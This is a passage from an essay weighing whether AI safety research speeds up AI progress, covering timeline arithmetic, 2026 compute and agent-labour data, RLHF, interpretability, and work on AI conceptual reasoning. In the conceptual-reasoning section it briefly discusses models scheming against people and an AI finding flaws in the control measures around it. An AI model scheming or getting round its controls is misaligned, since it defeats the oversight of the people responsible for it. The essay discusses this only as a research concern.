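
A capabilities researcher who works for 40 years would speed up AI by about three and a half hours. A safety researcher with Christiano's *B* of 0.1 would speed it up by half a minute a year, and one with a *B* of 10 by almost an hour a year. The invented safety paper, with its expected loss of 100 minutes, would do as much harm as 19 years of ordinary capabilities research. On these figures, a 1% chance of losing a week is a bold claim about a single paper.

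The 3% is only a guess, but spending data give a rough check on it. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that, if a company divides its research budget efficiently, 1% more of an input increases its research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. On that basis, 10% more staff would mean about 3% more research effort. Better algorithms provide only about 40% of the growth, so AI as a whole would progress a little over 1% faster. One researcher's share falls to about two and a half minutes. The two estimates agree quite well, given how rough both are.

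The number of researchers is a bigger source of uncertainty. If only the 3,000 people closest to the largest models make any difference, each of them accounts for 50 minutes a year and everyone else for nothing. Dividing by headcount also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to this assumption in economic models of research. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If everyone had adopted AlphaEvolve's 1% improvement, it would equal almost 400 years of work by an average researcher, at five minutes a year. So the average is a poor guide for people who have reason to think they are exceptional, and it probably overstates the effect of most others.

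### Whether small gains compound

Conjecture would say that five minutes now could turn into much more later. A little algebra shows why Shah denied this for exponential growth, in which capabilities, *C* (no longer Christiano's *C*), grow at a rate proportional to their current level:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*.

If AI capabilities grow exponentially at rate *k* from a starting level *C*₀, they reach a dangerous level *C*\* after a time of ln(*C*\*/*C*₀)/*k*. A discovery that instantly multiplies capabilities by 1 + *g* shortens this time by ln(1 + *g*)/*k*, which is how long the field would have taken to make the same gain without the discovery. This reduction doesn't depend on *C*\*, so the date moves by the same amount whether danger is two years away or twenty.

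Conjecture answered with the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment. If that investment grows at 20% a year, the discovery will have added far more than $2 billion after ten years. This is true, since $2 billion grows to about $12 billion. But suppose total investment is $100 billion and also grows at 20% a year. The extra $2 billion then puts investment 40 days ahead of schedule. Ten years later the total is about $620 billion, and the extra $12 billion still puts it 40 days ahead. Shah rightly asked why anyone would measure the effect in dollars, since the question is when AI becomes dangerous.

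One commenter suggested that Conjecture's claim might hold under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as capabilities rise. A simple version is d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², where capabilities become infinite after a time of 1/(*kC*). Raising capabilities by 1% then removes about 1% of the time left, which is 36 days if there are ten years to go and less than four days if there is one. An early gain therefore brings that date forward more than a late gain of the same proportion, because progress is slower early on and the field would have taken longer to make the gain without help. But the date moves forward only by the time the field would have taken, and this is true in any model where the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is.

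The result changes if the field is growing for other reasons. In Tadepalli's model, reaching a given level of technology takes a fixed amount of research, after allowing for duplicated effort. Suppose a discovery saves the field a month of work, and a year later the field has three times the staff and computing power. The field could then do that month's work in about ten days, so the discovery would put it only ten days ahead of schedule. After another year of such growth, the lead would shrink to about three days. This is one way the world could get back lost time, as Christiano expected, although the AI Impacts data on past technologies showed no sign of it. The world would get back less time if the field is growing because AI is improving, since the discovery then brings that growth forward too.

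A lasting change in the growth rate can do much more than a single gain. If AI progress were 1% faster from now on, a milestone ten years away would arrive 36 days sooner, and one twenty years away 72 days sooner. A speaker at the AI Engineer conference made the same point about slowing down, using a forecast in which the growth of computing power halves and distant milestones arrive much later. Conjecture's fear that GPT-2 and GPT-3 pushed the whole field towards ever larger models is best understood as a fear of a lasting change. Someone who founds a company or makes a method fashionable could cause one, but it's hard to see how an ordinary year of research would.

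### What limits AI progress in 2026

Christiano made his guesses before AI did much of its own research. If computing power is now the main limit, one more researcher matters less than he supposed. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Staff and chips seemed to replace each other easily when they counted computing power directly, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (anything above 1 means substitutes). The elasticity fell to about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If the second result is right, an extra researcher adds nothing unless the company can also run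 more experiments.

The data can't settle which result is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If that ratio changed much over the years, the second result could be badly wrong. The ratio also looks too low, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

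People in the field tend to favour the second result. When Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers what would hold back faster progress, most named the time it takes to run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also calls computing power a limit that may become more important as others shrink. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the following week it cut the chips assigned to one kind of Astra training by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed chips. Something similar probably happens when a researcher resigns, since colleagues can use the chips that researcher was using.

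Companies can increase their computing power, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's supply quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, and the leading developers together probably used less than half, so companies with enough money can still buy more. This makes money more important, relative to labour, as a way for one person's work to speed up AI.

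Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If the number of researchers triples and nothing else changes, the five-minute estimate for one person falls to less than two minutes.

AI's own labour is harder to include in these estimates. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' labour for every day of human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

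Multiplying the five minutes by four would be a mistake, because if everyone produces four times as much, the whole field moves faster and each person's share stays the same. The estimate depends instead on whether human work has become scarcer or easier to do without. At both companies people still choose the direction of research, and OpenAI expects the tasks that AI can't do to become the bottleneck. Someone good at those tasks could now matter more than before, while someone whose work an agent can do matters less. Agent use also varies widely, with the median OpenAI researcher using over $600 worth of AI a day and the top tenth using more than $7,000 worth.

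Using AI to do AI research also affects how much of an early gain lasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. They measure capabilities with an index that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. They roughly estimate that each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating. Taking Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value, they spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 and get about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, though they think the number is rising. Tadepalli asks a similar question with a different model, and progress keeps accelerating on its own in 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of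 computing power for either would prevent that acceleration.

For now, outside money, chips and staff still drive much of AI's growth, so the world may get back some of the time it loses when a discovery comes early. It will get back less if progress becomes self-sustaining. But a discovery made during that acceleration would speed up progress only slightly, because AI would soon have made it anyway.

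The evidence from 2026 could therefore move the estimate for an ordinary researcher in either direction, but it gives no reason to think the answer is weeks or months. Christiano's *C* has probably risen, as he predicted, because governments and companies now do more to prepare for dangerous AI. If *C* is 30 instead of 10, every figure in the table triples. None of these studies measures *B*, which ranges over a factor of 100 and depends on what the particular safety research makes possible.

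## Safety research that also makes AI more capable

A safety researcher deciding whether to hold back a project needs some idea of how much it would accidentally make AI more capable. People disagree about which effects to count and still argue about the effects of research that is several years old.

### What counts as a capabilities externality

Some people count a side effect of safety research as a capabilities externality only if it improves AI's general abilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) imagine a researcher who wants a model to score better on a safety test. The researcher could improve that score alone, or improve it by making the model more intelligent in general. Only the second approach has a capabilities externality. The general abilities they have in mind include reasoning, planning and accuracy on ordinary tasks, which researchers can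 measure with standard tests.

One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything the model has learned from. Models that score higher on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A researcher could therefore claim progress on safety just by building a better image model. But the trend suggests that even a model with perfect accuracy on ImageNet would score only about 88% on anomaly detection, so higher scores would require methods designed specifically for detecting anomalies. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how their method affects both safety and general capabilities. They suggest that the most cautious researchers choose work that leaves general capabilities roughly unchanged.

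Other people use the term for anything that makes AI more valuable. Christiano pointed out to Hendrycks that in this wider sense most successful safety research has externalities. Companies can't use unreliable models for many jobs, and a company like Google hesitates to release a model that confidently states falsehoods. Christiano thought this definition was too fuzzy to support an argument against such research. Hendrycks agreed that companies are more likely to deploy systems that look safe, and that this could make AI dangerous sooner, but he thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Talking about the dangers of AI also draws attention and money to it, but he didn't think anybody should keep quiet for that reason.

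The difference between the two senses matters for research on truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true, calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time, and honest if it reports what it internally represents as true. A model that reports its own mistaken belief is honest but inaccurate. Accuracy is a general capability, and Hendrycks warned that a model that was as good as possible at finding the truth would be a general research machine, which people would probably use for capabilities research. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend working on calibration and honesty. Christiano doubted that honesty research was harmless, because confident falsehoods were a major obstacle to selling language models. Both views can be right, because a model that admits when it is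 unsure is more useful to customers even if it reasons no better than before. Work on calibration can therefore have externalities in the wide sense without having any in the narrow one.

Even a narrow externality isn't always a good reason to avoid a project. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, but Christiano preferred to subtract one from the other:

value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

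where *X* is the harm of a unit of acceleration. Suppose one project produces a unit of safety and no acceleration, and another produces ten units of safety and one of acceleration. The first has the better ratio, but the second is worth more whenever 10 − *X* is greater than 1, which means when *X* is below 9. Someone who refused all work with externalities would choose the first project however small *X* was.

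"Safetywashing", a 2024 study by Richard Ren, Hendrycks and others, measured both safety and capability across many tests. It gave each of dozens of language models a single score based on ordinary capability tests, then checked how closely that score tracked the models' results on safety tests. Many of the safety tests tracked it closely, including a popular test of truthfulness. A company could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which the study's title refers to. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse. But a safety test's correlation with capability doesn't show that research on the same problem must make models more capable. Anomaly detection, for example, improves with general ability, but researchers have also found ways to improve it separately.

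### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the example people argue about most. People choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This lets them train a model to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as giving a helpful answer.

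Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on preferences about summaries, answers and code can amount to making it more intelligent in general. They would rather researchers teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, because this gives a model less information about how to do ordinary tasks.

OpenAI's alignment team used human feedback to make InstructGPT, and ChatGPT followed in late 2022. Critics say ChatGPT would have arrived much later without this work, and that ChatGPT's release pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AGI projects. If they are right, one piece of safety research sped up AI far more than Christiano's averages suggest.

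Christiano blamed the hype on the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anybody could use at the company's expense. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though the company believed demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano thought critics should object when a company generates hype to benefit itself, not when safety research makes a product more viable. He wasn't certain OpenAI had wanted the hype, but he thought the company clearly hadn't worried much about it.

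OpenAI was not the only company with the technique, since Anthropic also used it for its assistant. But former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so this was hardly an independent discovery, and one of Christiano's critics noted that safety-minded people were still doing most of the work on human feedback. Better evidence comes from outside the safety community, where Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that search engines, advertising systems and translation programs already learned from their users. Christiano saw nothing mysterious in the idea, which he summed up as building a large model and optimising for the thing you care about. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots would probably have tried this before long, though even a year's delay would have mattered if ChatGPT set off as much investment as the critics believe.

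Christiano was more sympathetic to people who object to building larger models just to study their dangers sooner. That speeds up AI more, because the researchers are trying to advance capabilities. They could also wait, since most of the easy discoveries will still be there once other people have built such models. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise suggest that safety researchers let the rest of the field improve capabilities and then study the results. But people who followed a ban on all safety research that might speed up AI would never do the work, even later, and would leave methods like human feedback to people with less interest in safety. The history of ChatGPT supports a more limited caution. Safety researchers who remove the main obstacle to selling a product should expect their employer to sell it, and they could ask about its plans before starting the work.

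### Interpretability

Interpretability research has a better reputation, but it too could help people build better models. The critic who credited safety-minded people with most of the work on human feedback expected it to do so, and cited H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets them use information from any earlier word but requires a lot of computation for long texts. Interpretability researchers had found that models use attention to continue patterns: if one word followed another earlier in the text, the model predicts that it will do so again. The H3 paper turned this finding into a test, showed that alternatives to attention that need less computation did badly on it, and introduced one that did well.

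Hendrycks replied that he couldn't name a leading model that interpretability research had made more accurate, and that the people who build models weren't getting useful ideas from it. This is consistent with the story of H3, because a finding can inspire a new design that no leading model uses. But Hendrycks was writing not long after ChatGPT appeared, and there may have been cases he didn't know of, because companies don't always publish where their improvements come from.

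Christiano thought interpretability research often contributes substantially to AI capabilities, especially when it reveals something important about what a model is doing. Those findings are also the most useful for safety. A ban on interpretability research would therefore lose its most valuable results, and it would also stop much work that has never helped anybody build a model. It makes more sense for researchers to watch for findings that explain why one design outperforms another, and to consider withholding them.

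### Teaching AI to do philosophy

Any boost that human feedback and interpretability gave to capabilities was a side effect, but some safety researchers now deliberately improve AI's conceptual reasoning. People use this kind of reasoning to argue about questions they can't settle with an experiment or a proof. Philosophy is full of such questions, and Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks that solving alignment may require a lot of conceptual research too.

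Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, expect that once AI can do conceptual reasoning as well as human experts, it may produce far more of it than people do unaided. It would then matter a great deal whether AI reached that point before it became dangerous. Ordinary training may not help much, because it relies on reliable feedback, and nobody can mark a philosophical argument as reliably as a sum. In *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, written for applicants to the MATS research training programme, Oesterheld says he wants to improve skills that companies' usual training will barely help. That training might even harm them, for example by teaching models to flatter their users.

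The index measures how well models reason in this way. For 60% of the score, models rate arguments against various positions, and the team compares their ratings with those of human experts. Another 20% depends on whether a model's opinions are consistent, for instance whether it considers *A* at least as probable as *A* and *B* together. The last 20% comes from questions about decision theory, in which a model has to reason about copies or predictions of itself. Human experts don't agree perfectly, so the team estimates that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on the first part. The highest realistic total is therefore

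0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

These results partly support both sides of the argument about whether conceptual reasoning is a separate ability. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other tests but not on this one. But scores have risen steadily since late 2024 as companies released more capable models, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the limit of the first part in about a year. If ordinary progress improves conceptual reasoning this quickly, deliberate work on it may bring the benefit forward by only a few months.

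One critic of such work argued that the same weaknesses in current models hold back both alignment research and capabilities research. The models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check their answers. A model without these faults would also be better at inventing new designs and choosing promising research directions. Improving a narrow skill can also improve others. Training on logic problems has made models better at mathematics, and asking models to think step by step looked like a harmless trick but led to today's reasoning models. Even if a method improved only a model's skill at philosophy, a company might use it to improve other skills.

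The critic also worried that earlier AI would leave less time for people whose work AI can't do for them, such as campaigners for a pause. The critic thought working on alignment directly would help at least as much, because a model that is good at alignment research is of little use if people can't trust it. The critic objected mainly that improving conceptual reasoning took unnecessary risks when other projects looked just as promising, but didn't claim to know that it was harmful on balance.

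A researcher who works on conceptual reasoning replied that the improvements could be narrow. For example, one of the few remaining speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them better at debating ethics in English. Improvements in philosophy might be similarly narrow. The researcher had seen older Claude models justify a choice in a decision-theory problem by stating that 0 is greater than 1, but couldn't remember them making such mistakes in other mathematics. A few examples might be enough to fix such an error.

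People who work on capabilities had also told the researcher that training on one kind of task usually doesn't help much with others, though they tended to see step-by-step reasoning as an exception. They said philosophical data would be too different from what models do for customers to help much. The researcher accepted that new training techniques often do carry over to other tasks, and so preferred other contributions, such as recording philosophers' conversations to use as training data.

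The researcher also expected any remaining effect on general abilities to be small, because AI companies already work hard on those. The critic thought this was contradictory, because if safety researchers can easily improve conceptual reasoning, and conceptual reasoning overlaps with capabilities research, some easy improvements in capabilities must remain. The researcher denied most of the overlap. When a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, a company can let a model make a billion attempts and reward the one that works. The researcher argued that this is a much better way to make a model creative at AI research than training it on philosophy. That answer is convincing for research tasks with a clear measure of success, but less so for deciding which questions to study, because nobody can check a billion answers there, just as nobody can in philosophy.

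In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) raises a different objection. In williawa's opinion, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and their poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming, or deliberately working against people while hiding it. Improving it could make them dangerous earlier and leave people less time to use them for simpler safety work. Supporters of improving it had already described scheming as "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but they expected the safety benefit to be greater. The researcher who gave the example of Ainu had a related worry about skills that no company is trying to improve but that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the measures people use to control it.

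The two objections are hard to reconcile, because the first critic thought conceptual reasoning was too closely connected with general ability to improve separately, while williawa considers the two almost independent. If williawa is right, work on conceptual reasoning will hardly speed up AI in general, but it may give models a dangerous skill sooner than they would otherwise have acquired it. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* offers a reason to accept some risk. If disaster is more likely to come from AI that produces plausible but worthless work than from AI that schemes, safety and capabilities researchers both have reason to solve the same problem.

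A ban on safety research that makes AI more capable would forbid work on philosophical training data even if the data brought AGI only a minute closer. It would also allow a project that made AI more likely to scheme, as long as the project didn't make AI more capable. For this kind of work, the effect on timelines seems to be the smaller part of the problem.

### Solving the problems that companies can see

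Safety research might also make AI dangerous sooner without making it more capable. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it, and illegible if they are likely to overlook it. Leaders probably won't release an AI while they can see a serious problem with it. Once researchers have solved all the legible problems, leaders will release it with the illegible problems unsolved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value because, like capabilities research, it brings forward the release date and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

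Dai's examples of legible problems include stopping a model from helping terrorists build biological weapons. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because most readers won't see why they matter, but Dai has pointed to unsolved philosophical questions, including questions about morality. He thinks the most important work is making such problems legible, because leaders who understand a problem have a reason to wait. Once leaders have noticed a problem, solving it removes that reason, which can turn a useful project into a harmful one if other illegible problems remain.

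One reader doubted that leaders would wait. The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. When others raised similar doubts, Dai answered that his argument could be restricted to problems that are likely to delay a release. That restriction answers the objection, but the argument may then apply to very few problems. Another reader pointed out that an AI could also cause a disaster during training or testing, which delaying its release would not prevent.

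Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that capabilities researchers could use the same defense, saying that everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable, so they can work on capability and trust others with safety. The commenter thought the cases differed because capabilities researchers are themselves building something dangerous. Dai pointed out that even a dangerous AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

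Dai suggests in footnotes that Christiano might defend work on human feedback by arguing that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, before a less legible one, such as aligning models whose work people can no longer judge. Dai would ask him whether even less legible problems might be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter complained instead that methods like human feedback often make the illegible problems worse.

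If Dai is wrong about what leaders will do, acting on his advice could do harm. One reader who had been thinking about biological, chemical and nuclear threats from AI decided to care slightly less about protecting people from them. If companies release their models anyway, that decision leaves people less protected.

The tests that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend wouldn't detect the harm Dai describes, because researchers can solve a visible problem without making a model more intelligent. Dai's advice also differs sharply from a ban on safety research that makes AI more capable. It counts against teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, even though this hardly improves their general abilities, and it favours getting people to take neglected philosophical problems seriously.

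### The argument that safety makes failure worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present a more general argument against safety measures. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. It is better to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to help her reach a height from which the fall would kill her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

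1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful AI can be expected to be when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because these precautions don't let scalpels or burglars become more dangerous over time. They offer the argument partly as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

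Much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI is sure to fail without a certain safety measure, and with it fails with probability *p* but does *k* times as much harm. The measure is worth having if *p* × *k* is less than 1. If a later failure would be ten times as bad, the measure has to prevent more than 90% of failures, and if it would be a thousand times as bad, more than 99.9%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become this reliable, because they depend on fallible people and institutions and because near-perfect safety takes far more precise control than destruction does. They also argue that even if AI helps to improve safety as fast as it becomes more dangerous, the danger will sometimes get ahead of safety, and the later this happens, the more damage AI can do.

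They are also sceptical of measures that limit the damage of a failure, partly because these can make it harder to predict when the failure will happen. Suppose the harm equals the square of AI's power, so a failure at power 10 does 100 units of harm. If a measure makes failure equally likely at power 5 and power 15, the average power is still 10, but the average harm rises to (25 + 225) ÷ 2 = 125. They make an exception for measures that are like handles on the rock, which help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab when she slips.

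The argument concentrates on the first failure, and Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which doing so is clearly a mistake. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. People should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the future of AI is less certain than the future in this case. A small disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one, and if AI seems safe, it may attract more money and become dangerous sooner.

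The argument depends on what people do after an early failure. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, at least for a while, but an AI company might carry on as before. Withholding the safety measure would then have caused an extra disaster without preventing the worse one later. xAI got a Pentagon contract after Grok's outburst, which is some evidence that companies can carry on, although the outburst killed nobody and a disaster with 10,000 deaths would surely get a stronger response. Someone who withholds a safety measure accepts such a disaster in the hope of that response.

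The argument against safety research is strongest for measures that a company needs before it can build or sell a more powerful system, whether or not those measures themselves make AI more capable. It gives no reason to avoid research that persuades a company to pull back, such as clear evidence that a model is dangerous.

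## The objection that the rule would forbid all economic life

The joke about hermits began as a comment under *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. 307th had remarked that anything connected to AI could conceivably advance timelines. A reader extended this to the whole economy and then to nature, and concluded that learning to survive on sunlight might be "a crucial alignment research priority".

### The objection as a reductio

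A reductio refutes a claim by deriving something false or absurd from it. Written out in full, the joke becomes:

1. People should avoid every act that could conceivably shorten timelines.
2. Taking part in the economy could conceivably shorten timelines.
3. So people should avoid taking part in the economy.
4. But that is absurd, because a baker may obviously go on selling bread.
5. So it is false that people should avoid every act that could conceivably shorten timelines.

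Premise 2 is hard to deny. A baker pays taxes, and governments spend some of that money on research. The bakery may use software from Microsoft, which has invested billions in OpenAI, and a customer who designs chips may work better after eating breakfast there. These links only have to be possible, not likely. One reader who agreed that worried people should avoid paralysis thought this would matter more as AI became a larger part of the economy. More jobs will then have an obvious connection to AI, even if they do nothing to speed it up.

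The objection refutes the principle that people should not do anything that could possibly make a catastrophe more likely. It doesn't bear on whether earlier AI is more dangerous. A rule against work expected to do more harm than good would still allow baking, because bread does people good and nobody has a reason to expect much harm from it. A rule against work intended to advance AI would also allow it, because a baker isn't trying to do that. Someone who holds either rule can still object to a job training OpenAI's next model.

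The objection therefore can't support 307th's advice that most people should stop thinking "I'm worried this will advance timelines" and ask only how to reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes answered that some acts shorten timelines a great deal for almost no benefit. People who have decided not to think about timelines won't notice which acts those are.

### Slippery slopes and heaps

A slippery slope argument is a prediction about what people will do, such as that those who give up capabilities research will later give up safety research, and eventually everything else. 307th makes a similar claim, that people who work on alignment are becoming paralysed and afraid even to publish. Evidence could confirm or refute that claim, but the quotations 307th collected show only that some people have this fear, not that it is spreading. The hermitage objection is about what the rule implies. The possibility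 version implies that all worried people should quit their jobs, even if none of them ever do.

The objection also differs from the puzzle of the heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. The job-seeker who wrote to Soares could have made a similar argument. Research on OpenAI's next model is unacceptable, and programming OpenAI's web pages is only slightly further from AI. Working at a hedge fund that invests in AI is a little further away, followed by non-AI engineering at Google and, many steps later, baking. If neighbouring jobs are always too similar to deserve different verdicts, baking is unacceptable too.

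That argument is weak, because the same reasoning would show that nobody ever grows up, since no single day turns a child into an adult. People draw lines in such series all the time, and they can be sure about the cases at either end without knowing exactly where the line belongs. The hermitage objection doesn't need a series of small steps. The baker's work could conceivably speed up AI, and the possibility version of the rule forbids everything that has any chance at all of doing so, which leaves no room to draw a line that would exempt the baker.

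### Ways to answer the objection

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could accept the conclusion and move to the woods. But even a hermit who picks berries could conceivably affect the local economy, so the possibility version forbids that life too. Even strict advocates of withdrawal don't expect people to go this far. Leake suggests that people who find it hard to keep their ideas about AI private should stop thinking about AI and take up a computer game. Yet gaming could also speed up AI by adding to demand for chips from Nvidia, which sold to gamers long before it sold to AI companies.

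A more sensible reply is to ignore effects below a certain size. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* takes this view of ChatGPT subscriptions. Ngo would like AI to develop more slowly, but thinks that what safety researchers pay for ChatGPT is obviously negligible for OpenAI.

The threshold has to concern expected time, not probability. If people ignored every chance below 1%, they could accept a 0.9% chance of bringing AI ten years closer, an expected loss of about a month, but they could not accept an act that was certain to bring it one second closer. The threshold also has to apply to a whole course of action. At five minutes a year, an ordinary capabilities researcher speeds up AI by a little over a second each working day. If a one-minute threshold applied to each day separately, it would allow every day's work even though the year's total exceeds a minute.

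One commenter on 307th's post suggested, in effect, a threshold that depends on experience. In the commenter's view, people early in their careers can worry less about accidentally advancing capabilities, since they may otherwise end up paralysed, but they should become more careful as they advance. This makes sense if a beginner's results are less likely to matter. But anyone who sets a threshold has given up the possibility version of the rule. The threshold is a shortcut for estimating harm, so that people don't have to consider the effect on AI of small acts such as buying lunch. Whether a larger effect is worth accepting still depends on what good the act does.

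Others might count only direct contributions, so that people may bake bread but not write the code that trains a model. But "direct" is hard to define. If it means that nobody else's decision comes between the act and faster AI, hardly any contribution is direct, since a researcher's idea makes no difference until colleagues use it. If it means working on the models themselves, correcting a trivial error in the code counts but giving the company a billion dollars doesn't. Mowshowitz, by contrast, put funding capabilities work in the same category as doing it. People who give this reply may really care about what the worker is trying to achieve, in which case they hold the purpose version.

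The best reply is that nobody holds the rule the joke attacks. The reader mocked a sentence by 307th, who was describing other people's views in order to criticise them. The objection therefore doesn't refute Soares, Mowshowitz or Conjecture, but it does apply to anyone who tells a programmer to leave OpenAI because a web page "could" help the company, since the same principle would require the bakery to close.

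Opponents of withdrawal can make the same mistake in reverse. One of them wrote elsewhere that the more accurate attitude to research was "if you can imagine it advancing alignment, you should do it". A researcher with enough imagination who followed this advice should build the most dangerous model possible, because somebody might learn something from it.

### Why nobody could obey the rule

Refusing to do something could conceivably shorten timelines too, which is a worse problem for the possibility version than requiring people to live as hermits. For example, 307th argues that governments are more likely to pause AI if leading AI researchers tell them it's dangerous. If every worried researcher leaves the field, the remaining experts will say that no pause is necessary, and AI may arrive sooner.

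In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. They included senior people at all the major Western laboratories. If everyone who worried about AI had already left these companies, few people would have been there to sign. One of 307th's readers thought that warnings are more credible from people whose pay doesn't depend on AI, such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. That may well be true, but the possibility version would permit leaving only if leaving could not speed up AI, and nobody can be sure of that.

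The same problem affects small purchases. Clark also discusses an argument by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that computing power might become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years because AI will need so much of it. Buying a laptop gives money to chip makers, and not buying one leaves slightly more manufacturing capacity for AI companies, so either choice could conceivably speed up AI.

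Suppose a programmer at an AI company can either stay or resign. The possibility version forbids staying if that could lead to earlier AI than resigning would, and forbids resigning if that could lead to earlier AI than staying would. The programmer can't rule out either possibility, so the rule forbids both. It also forbids taking unpaid leave, which could lead to earlier AI than staying or resigning would. The rule allows an option only if it couldn't lead to earlier AI than any alternative would, and no real option meets that condition.

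A very demanding rule might still be correct. But a rule that forbids every option can't guide anyone, because it forbids living as a hermit just as it forbids running OpenAI.

A defender could measure every act against doing nothing. People could then obey the rule by doing nothing, since that can't shorten timelines compared with itself. But it isn't clear what doing nothing means for the programmer, who must act either way, by going to work every day to keep the job or by writing a letter to resign. If it means lying still, people would have to starve to obey the rule. A defender could also say that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, and so count only the acts that speed up AI. That distinction also has difficulties, which philosophers discuss as the paralysis argument.

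It's more natural to compare the options. If possible speeding effects count, possible slowing effects must count too. Suppose the programmer's choice can change the date by a week or not at all. The expected speedup from staying is then

(*p* − *q*) × 1 week.

If *p* is 3% and *q* is 2%, staying brings AI closer by a hundredth of a week, or about 100 minutes. People could always obey a rule to choose whatever delays AI most in expectation. It would hardly ever require them to become hermits, because campaigning for a treaty will probably delay AI more than giving up bread. But under that rule, only the date AI arrives matters. Someone who also considers the good each option would do is using the expected-harm version.

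Counting both kinds of effect also answers a worry about the expected-harm version. If human extinction is bad enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that a loaf of bread hastens it might seem to outweigh the value of the bread. But the loaf might also delay AI, perhaps by feeding someone who works for a regulator, and that chance has to be multiplied by the same enormous loss. Only the difference between the two chances matters. They may not cancel exactly, since a richer world can spend more on AI, but then people have to argue about how large the difference is, not just point out that the loaf could conceivably do harm.

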